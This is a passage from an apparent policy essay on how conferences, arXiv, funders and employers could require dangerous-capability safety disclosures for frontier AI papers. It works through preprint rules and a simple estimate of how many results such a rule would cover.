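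Authors could comply with the ban by posting preprints more than a month before the deadline. A graduate student told Pranav and colleagues that people at better-resourced institutions had a better chance of doing this. In 2023, with the ban still in force, about a fifth of published papers were on arXiv before the deadline, most of them presumably posted early enough to comply.

Critics said the ban hurt early-career researchers, who couldn't promote their work while similar papers were appearing. The ACL's executive committee dropped the ban in early 2024. Authors may now post and discuss their work under their own names, though the ACL cautions them not to overpublicise it before acceptance.

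The share of early preprints nearly doubled between 2023 and 2024, which suggests that the ban had kept many authors from posting early. Preprints were already becoming more common, so the repeal may not explain the whole rise. Pranav and colleagues conclude that the ban reduced some of the advantages of well-resourced researchers, but they found no evidence that it protected the underrepresented researchers it was meant to help. Of the 75 researchers they surveyed, 46.7% thought preprints made no difference to whether their papers were accepted. One respondent asked, "Why not just go straight to arXiv and skip peer review altogether?"

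The ACL's ban is relevant to a safety rule because it shows that conferences can change when authors post preprints, provided the authors want to be accepted and anyone can check the date. But the ACL asked for a delay of a few months, and most of the people it asked needed the publication. At NeurIPS 2026 the same ban would have lasted almost six months, and a company with a new model to sell would probably have given up the paper rather than wait.

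A venue could let authors post whenever they like and make its condition apply from the first public version. If a company put a frontier paper on arXiv in March without the required statement on dangerous-capability tests, it couldn't add the statement in May and qualify. Organisers would need links to every public version. ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing service for ACL conferences, already has a similar requirement that authors declare non-anonymous preprints when they submit. The rule wouldn't reach authors who never submit, but it would give the others a reason to include the safety information in the first public version, which is when most people first read the paper.

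### Whether arXiv could set its own condition

If arXiv refused frontier papers that lacked safety information, authors could no longer use it to escape a conference's rule. Its volunteer moderators screen papers for relevance and basic scholarly standards before they go online, but don't peer-review them.

arXiv already has one rule that depends on journals and conferences. *Attention Authors* (2025) explains that since October 2025, arXiv has considered review articles and position papers in computer science only after they have passed peer review and been accepted by a journal or conference. According to The Decoder, authors have to supply proof, and ordinary research papers are unaffected. If arXiv extended the requirement to papers that introduce frontier models, a paper rejected by NeurIPS would stay off arXiv too, at least until another venue accepted it.

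That would be a drastic change for a server whose purpose is to share research quickly. arXiv adopted the 2025 rule to reduce the number of AI-written surveys its moderators had to handle, and even this limited rule may have had side effects. Antoniak (2026) points out in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* that arXiv gave no quantitative evidence for it. AI-written text was more common in review papers, but other papers are so much more numerous that they included almost six times as many AI-written papers. Antoniak also estimates that the section on computers and society could lose half its papers. A rule for frontier research could similarly fall hardest on outside groups that test companies' models.

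Authors could also post their papers elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Repository told Stanford researchers affected by the change that they could post their papers there and get a permanent identifier immediately. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, went further than arXiv and turned away most papers on AI models for about three months from November 2025. Its director writes that one purpose was to encourage authors to distribute their work in other ways (Cohen, 2026). That helps an overloaded server, but a safety rule would fail if authors distributed the restricted work elsewhere.

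arXiv's main concern is still volume. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and almost 9,000 support tickets arising from them. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, which it called a stopgap while it improved its moderation. The limit applies to the person who submits the paper, so telescoper (2026), a science blogger, expected large collaborations to have their co-authors take turns.

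Submissions rose again in October, the limit's first month, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October has one more day than September, and the daily average rose by only about 1%, so submissions might have grown faster without the limit.

arXiv may not be able to enforce even its existing rules. In May it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-generated work. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) quotes doubts about whether staff could apply such a policy to so many papers.

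arXiv might still be able to check a simple disclosure. If one in a hundred of October's submissions concerned frontier models, moderators would have about 420 to check. Confirming that each had a link to a system card, or a statement that no tests took place, might take five minutes a paper, or 35 hours in all. If reviewing a safety case took 40 hours, reviewing one for each paper would take almost 17,000 hours a month. arXiv could therefore ask for a disclosure but could not judge a safety case, and a company that didn't want to make the disclosure could post the paper on its own site.

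### How many results a rule would reach

To illustrate how these gaps add up, suppose researchers produce 100 frontier results in a year that a safety rule ought to cover. They submit 40% to participating venues and declare 60% of those as in scope, and organisers properly check 70% of the declared ones. The rule then covers about 17 results (100 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7). Of the other 83, 60 never reach a participating venue, 16 go undeclared and about seven get an inadequate check.

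The next table shows the effect of raising each share by 20 percentage points, one at a time. The last row shows a hypothetical case in which a stricter rule improves declarations and checks but drives some authors away.

| Scenario | Submitted | Declared in scope | Properly checked | Results covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40% | 60% | 70% | 17 |
| More results submitted | 60% | 60% | 70% | 25 |
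| More papers declared | 40% | 80% | 70% | 22 |
| More papers checked | 40% | 60% | 90% | 22 |
| Stricter rule, fewer submissions | 25% | 80% | 90% | 18 |

Getting more results into participating venues helps most, because that share starts lowest. Submitting every result to them would raise the total to 42, compared with 28 for perfect declarations and 24 for perfect checking. In the last row, the stricter rule gains almost nothing because the extra care applies to fewer papers.

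Venues can raise the share of results submitted to a venue with the rule by adopting it together, as the ICMJE journals did with trial registration. But suppose that, of the 60 results not submitted to such a venue at the start, 30 go to other venues and 30 appear only on arXiv or company sites. Even if every venue adopted the rule, submissions would reach only 70%, and the rule would cover 29 of the 100 results.

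Funders could cover some of the research that a venue's rule misses if they made the same safety disclosure a condition of a grant, wherever the researchers publish. They already have some influence over publication terms. For example, the NEJM lets authors put a version of their article in a public repository if a funder such as the Wellcome Trust requires it, according to Sherpa Romeo. But grants mostly pay for university research, and a frontier company that funds its own work can ignore their conditions.

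Employers have the widest reach, because they can set conditions on anything their staff make public, including preprints and blog posts. A university could require its researchers to file a test plan before evaluating a frontier model. If every frontier company did the same for its own results, and the rates of declaration and checking did not change, coverage would rise from 17 to 42. The companies would have to agree to this, and an outside auditor would have to check results that appear only on a company's site, because those have no conference reviewer. Otherwise, the share of work that is checked would fall as the share under a rule rose.
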